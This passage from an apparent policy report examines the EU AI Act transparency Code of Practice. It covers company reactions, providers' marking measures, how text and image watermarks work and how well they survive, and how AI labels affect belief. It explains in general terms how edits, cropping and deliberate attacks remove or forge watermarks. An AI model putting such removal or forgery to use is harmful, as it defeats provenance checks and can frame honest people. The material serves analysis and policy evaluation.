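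Some civil society groups wanted a stricter text. In April, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, asked for stronger rules on privacy, records of how content was made, open-weight models and public reporting. It warned that people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, so companies would handle it inconsistently without explicit guidance.

WITNESS had limited success. The final Code encourages signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata and to separately store any they need. But it did not restore the rule on open-weight models, and signatories must show their compliance documents to authorities on request but need not publish them.

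Losing the rule on open-weight models is more serious than losing the text certificate, because the rule would have addressed a larger problem. Still, Bontcheva and colleagues conceded in the first draft that marks in such models have inherently limited security, since anyone who downloads the model also receives the watermarking key in some form. The text certificate was an addition to watermarking in both drafts, although PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on advertising, described it as an alternative. It would have helped honest users prove that a text came from an AI system, but would have done nothing about dishonest ones.

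Dropping the indication of certainty seems harder to justify, because a fact-checker may then be unable to tell a clear match from a borderline one.

### Google's and Meta's reservations

Google and Meta both criticised the rules while signing the Code in July 2026. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026), Massin, Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, argued that adding regulatory complexity while the technology is still evolving could conflict with Europe's goals of competitiveness and simplification. She also warned that too many overlapping labels and legal disclosures would make it harder for people to get clear context. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026), Reinisch, Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, similarly said that too many different labels could overwhelm people and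 would add complexity for providers.

The worry about labels is reasonable, but it applies more to the deployers' duty to label content. It has little to do with the marking duty on Google and Meta as makers of AI systems, because marks are invisible. The common EU icon should reduce the variety of labels if enough organisations use it. The complaint about complexity is more relevant to marking, since signatories have to build detection tools before common standards for watermarks exist.

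The Commission does not appear to have replied directly to either company. On its page about the signatories, it promises those who sign the Code "legal certainty and reduced administrative burden". It also planned to launch two task forces in September 2026, where signatories could share good practice and comment on how the measures work.

### What the main providers have in place

By 2 December 2026, when the grace period for existing systems ended, the largest providers had announced many of the measures the Code requires. They have made the most progress on images. OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images in 2024 and now combines it with SynthID, Google's watermark, according to a company statement relayed by the news site Coinlive. OpenAI also has a public tool for checking whether an image came from its systems.

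Massin says Google is also working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA on watermarking with SynthID. Apple and ElevenLabs have not signed the Code, so companies outside it may still use compatible marks. If many companies share one watermark, fact-checkers have fewer detectors to try, but the companies become more dependent on Google's technology.

Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reports that Anthropic described in August how it would watermark Claude's text answers. According to InfoQ (2026), the watermark works the same way on Claude's website, its developer interface, the programming tool Claude Code and partners' cloud services. The watermark does not contain the customer's identity or the prompt. Google has put SynthID into its Gemini products and released a text version that other developers can use. It is less clear what OpenAI does about ChatGPT's text, which the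 Code also requires it to watermark.

Meta's detection tool seemed less advanced. In July, Reinisch described it as a "research demo" for checking whether an image came from Meta AI. The Code requires a working detection tool for every type of content a signatory's systems generate.

Common technical standards are also still missing. On 2 December, the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the EU was still working out uniform marking standards and detailed rules for making detectors work together. Companies therefore already had to mark content but, in some situations, did not yet know which standard to follow.

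## How well do watermarks, signed metadata and labels work?

Image watermarks survive most of what people ordinarily do to pictures. Text watermarks are weaker, especially if the text is short or someone has edited it. A determined person can usually remove either kind.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Text watermarks work by changing how the model makes this random choice.

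The easiest scheme to explain is the "green list", which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed:

1. A secret rule uses the previous token to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for example half and half.
2. The software makes the green tokens somewhat more likely, and the model picks as usual.
3. A detector that knows the rule rebuilds the lists for each position in a text and counts the green tokens.

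People who don't know the rule use green tokens about half the time. The detector calculates how far a text departs from that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. If γ is 0.5 and the detector flags texts with a z-score above 4, it should wrongly flag about 32 in a million human texts.

| Text | Green tokens | z | Alarm? |
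|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 (65%) | 4.2 | Yes |
| 100 tokens, unedited | 65 (65%) | 3.0 | No |
| 200 tokens, edited | 115 (57.5%) | 2.1 | No |

The second text has the same share of green tokens as the first, but half as much evidence. It would need 70 green tokens to be flagged. The provider could lower the threshold to z = 3, but the detector would then wrongly flag about 1,350 human texts in a million.

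Predictable text is also hard to mark. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", nearly every person or model continues with "dog", whichever list the word is on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector caught 98.4% of about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, typically ones the model had memorised.

The figure of 32 in a million is optimistic. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), detectors that use this z-score raise more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts. Repetition can also cause false alarms, because a phrase containing green words adds to a human text's score each time it appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

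### Claude's watermark and the dispute over quality

Anthropic said on 14 August 2026, in *How Claude's text watermark works*, that it would use a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, Nature, 2024) describes the method. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, rather than using a green list. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random, and the winners meet in the next round with new scores. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

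Suppose the model gives "grey" a 60% chance and "overcast" 40%, and there is only one match. Both candidates are "grey" 36% of the time, and the candidates are different words 48% of the time. Averaged over all possible keys, each word wins half of those mixed matches. "Grey" therefore comes out 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, the same as without a watermark. But the winner has a score of 1 in 62% of cases instead of 50%, and a detector can measure this difference over many words. If the model were 99% sure of one word, the figure would be only 50.5%, so this method also works poorly on predictable text.

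Some writers were furious about Anthropic's plan. The blogger John Gruber argued in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026) that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a watermark must sometimes replace the best word with a worse one. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* accused AI companies of treating words as interchangeable.

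The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed a similar watermark while at OpenAI in 2022, disagreed. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he argued that an ordinary chatbot answer is already a random draw from a vast number of about equally good answers, so a watermark can steer the draw without making the answer worse.

Aaronson is right about the mathematics. Gruber's objection applies to green lists, which do change the probabilities, but not to a tournament with two candidates per match. The tournament still makes different answers somewhat less varied, a drawback Dathathri and colleagues accepted. They also describe a version with more candidates per match, which makes the watermark stronger and the text worse. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which would rule that version out, but it has not disclosed its settings.

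The main evidence on how watermarking affects the quality of responses comes from Google DeepMind. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini users' questions to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million responses with and without the watermark. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

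Gruber objected that nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down because one word was second best. His objection is fair, but a second test partly answers it. Human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality. This test used Gemma 7B, a small model far weaker than today's best. Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on Claude's content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures in its explanation.

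### Short, edited and translated text

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculated how quickly editing weakens a watermark like this. Each token's score depends on the token itself and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil five scores. If an editor replaces a share δ of the tokens at random, the signal falls to (1 − δ)⁵ of its original strength. Replacing 10% leaves 59% of the signal, and detection with the same confidence then requires nearly three times as much text.

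They also simulated a detector that could return "inconclusive". With 10% of the tokens replaced, it detected 24% of marked texts of 200 tokens and 90% of those of 3,200 tokens. It returned "inconclusive" for about two-thirds of the shorter texts. The Code of Practice requires watermarks in texts of 200 tokens or more, so a text that must be watermarked can be too short for reliable detection. The simulated watermark used a single round, whereas Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30, so real detectors may do better.

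Providers can easily overestimate how well their detectors work if they test them only on unedited output. Delbianco and colleagues set their detector's thresholds using unedited text, then replaced 15% of the tokens in the marked texts. The detector missed between 80% and 99.8% of the edited texts.

Finding a watermark doesn't prove that an AI system wrote the text either. If Claude translates a student's Polish essay into English, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. The Guidelines don't require marks on translations, so Anthropic is marking more than it has to, which makes each mark less informative. Anthropic also warned that text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic later explained that a light proofread usually leaves too few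 of Claude's own words to detect.

### Whether outsiders can check

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. The watermark may be unreliable for six older ones if a developer changes the default settings for how the model picks words. Only eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and some business customers could use the detector.

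Without the secret key, it is hard to verify a company's claim that its model watermarks text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried a published method of asking a model the same kind of question many times and looking for word preferences that depend on the preceding text. In ten set-ups, the method never found a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has one.

A redesigned test found a shift in word choice of 0.57 in Fable, against 0.07 and 0.12 in two Claude models that were not yet watermarked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, with refusals concentrated in certain test conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the test's preset rules. Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, and one of them showed a shift as large as Fable's. This suggests that the watermark caused the shift, although an unwatermarked open model, Qwen3-8B, also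 showed a shift of 0.59.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) criticises Article 50 for requiring neither a shared test protocol nor an independent audit, and for letting providers control the tools that read their marks. Unlike a researcher with a chatbot account, the AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems.

### Images, audio and video

Images have more room for a watermark than text does, because small changes to millions of pixels are invisible. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested 25 versions of openly available image watermarks on 85 images. Each watermark hid a string of bits (ones and zeros), and the researchers counted how many they could still read correctly after 14 everyday alterations, compared with the half that guessing would get right.

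The 18 versions that met the researchers' standards all survived compression, resizing, blurring and changes in brightness. PixelSeal, which offered the best balance of quality, robustness and cost, kept 98.8% of its bits after ordinary JPEG compression. Cropping did much more damage. When the researchers kept only the middle half of each image's width and height, the TrustMark and Video Seal watermarks fell to chance level, while PixelSeal kept 83% of its bits and WAM kept 96%. For PixelSeal's 256 bits, 83% is still about 10 standard deviations above chance, so a detector that knows which bits to expect would easily recognise the watermark.

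False alarms were a serious problem for TrustMark, whose own detector reported a watermark in 2% to 4% of checks on unmarked images, depending on the variant. At that rate, a million such checks would produce at least 20,000 false alarms, compared with 32 for the idealised text detector. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the specific bits the provider embedded instead of accepting any valid message. This would be easy for a provider that puts the same message in every image.

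The evidence on audio and video is more limited. The ranking included only watermarks that kept at least 95% of their bits after one common form of compression (MP3 for audio, H.264 for video). AudioSeal ranked first for audio, based on 46 clips, and PixelSeal ranked first for video, based on only six clips of two and a half seconds each.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested only watermarks that anyone can download, so commercial watermarks may perform differently. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results for a variant of Google's image watermark, but Google DeepMind ran those tests itself.

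### Deliberate removal and forgery

Deliberate attacks are a harder test for watermarks than everyday alterations. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that one class of attack removes invisible watermarks from images. They also cite experiments in which attackers evaded detection with less visible damage than JPEG compression causes. For text, Aaronson concedes that people can remove watermarks like Claude's with a little extra work, and calls this their central technical drawback.

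Two theoretical results suggest that better engineering will not fully solve this. The first, by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, shows that an attacker can remove any watermark without making the content worse, as Delbianco and colleagues explain. It assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is as good as the original, and can make alterations that preserve quality. Those assumptions are plausible for everyday prose, since many people have access to capable AI systems. They are less plausible for content whose quality the attacker cannot judge, such as a specialist report.

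The second result, by Sadasivan and colleagues in 2025, applies to any detector that tries to tell human text from machine text. Let d measure how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Given one random text of each kind, the detector picks out the machine text with probability at most ½ + d − d²/2. If d is 0.2, even the best possible detector is right at most 68% of the time. The limit applies whatever d is, but it is severe only when d is small. A watermark raises the limit by making the two kinds of text more different, until editing brings them closer together again.

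Marks can also be forged to make human content look AI-generated. A forger could do this to discredit a genuine document or frame an honest student. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that text watermarks are vulnerable to attackers who learn to imitate them. Signed metadata is much harder to forge, because the forger would need the provider's private key. But even a genuine signature can mislead, because Claude signs files it has only processed as well as those it has generated.

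### Lost metadata and open-weight models

Signed metadata is easily lost, even when nobody intends to deceive. Screenshotting, uploading, re-saving or resizing a file can remove or invalidate the record, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues.

Software can help recover a lost record by looking up an identifier in the image's watermark or by matching the image's fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried both methods on the same images after harsher alterations, including screenshots and pasting the image onto another photograph. At least one method worked for 69% of the copies. Adding a watermark can also stop fingerprints from matching. With one standard type of fingerprint, 62% of the watermarked images no longer matched their originals.

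Open-weight models are a larger gap. SynthID-Text changes only how the software picks each token, not the model itself. People who run the model on their own computers control that software, so they can leave the watermark out. Dathathri and colleagues accept that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult.

Developers can instead train a model so that the watermark is part of the model itself, as Stable Signature does for image generators. Removing the watermark is then harder than deleting a line of code, but users can still do it by retraining the model. The final Code does not require this kind of watermark.

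### How many generators mark their output

The best count of how many systems use watermarks and labels comes from *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), which examined 50 widely used AI image generators. It found adequate watermarking in 19 of them (38%) and deepfake labelling in four (8%). Article 50 did not yet apply, so these figures are a baseline and do not measure compliance.

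Marking has spread since then. In June 2026, *AI Watermarking* (2026) still described it as limited but growing, and most common for images. Text lagged behind partly for commercial reasons. Aaronson says OpenAI's leaders decided against using his watermark mostly because they feared customers would switch to a competitor without one. A good argument for a legal duty on every provider is that it removes much of this disadvantage.

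### Whether labels change what people believe

A label may make people distrust true content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants thus treated a label about how a headline was made as a mild warning about its accuracy.

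Labels may also make people trust unlabelled content too much. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this with fact-checkers' warnings. When some false headlines carried a warning, participants rated the others as more accurate than did a control group that saw no warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

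Those warnings were about falsehood, so AI labels could have a smaller effect. But the conditions under Article 50 are similar, because many realistic fakes will have no label. Private individuals don't have to label theirs, and fraudsters will ignore the requirement.

### Whether catching ordinary use is enough

Defenders of watermarks accept most of these limits but argue that watermarks only need to work in ordinary use, since most people never try to remove them. In *this is fine*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers watermarking clearly worthwhile if its drawbacks are small, and doubts that it noticeably harms quality.

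The reply is convincing for images from large providers. Compressing and posting an image will probably remove its metadata but not its watermark, so the Code's second layer can still identify the image as AI-generated. The main exceptions are heavily cropped images and images from generators that don't mark their output.

The case for watermarking is weaker for text. A long, unedited essay should be detectable, but most social media posts and product reviews fall below the Code's 200-token threshold. People also routinely edit generated text, and the simulations suggest that moderate editing often makes the result for a short text inconclusive. The developer James Padolsey, quoted on Daring Fireball, complains that text watermarks concentrate suspicion on ordinary users and are weakest against deliberate deception. A teacher who relied on watermarks alone would miss a student who carefully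 rewrote a chatbot's essay, and might accuse a student who wrote her own essay and had Claude translate it.
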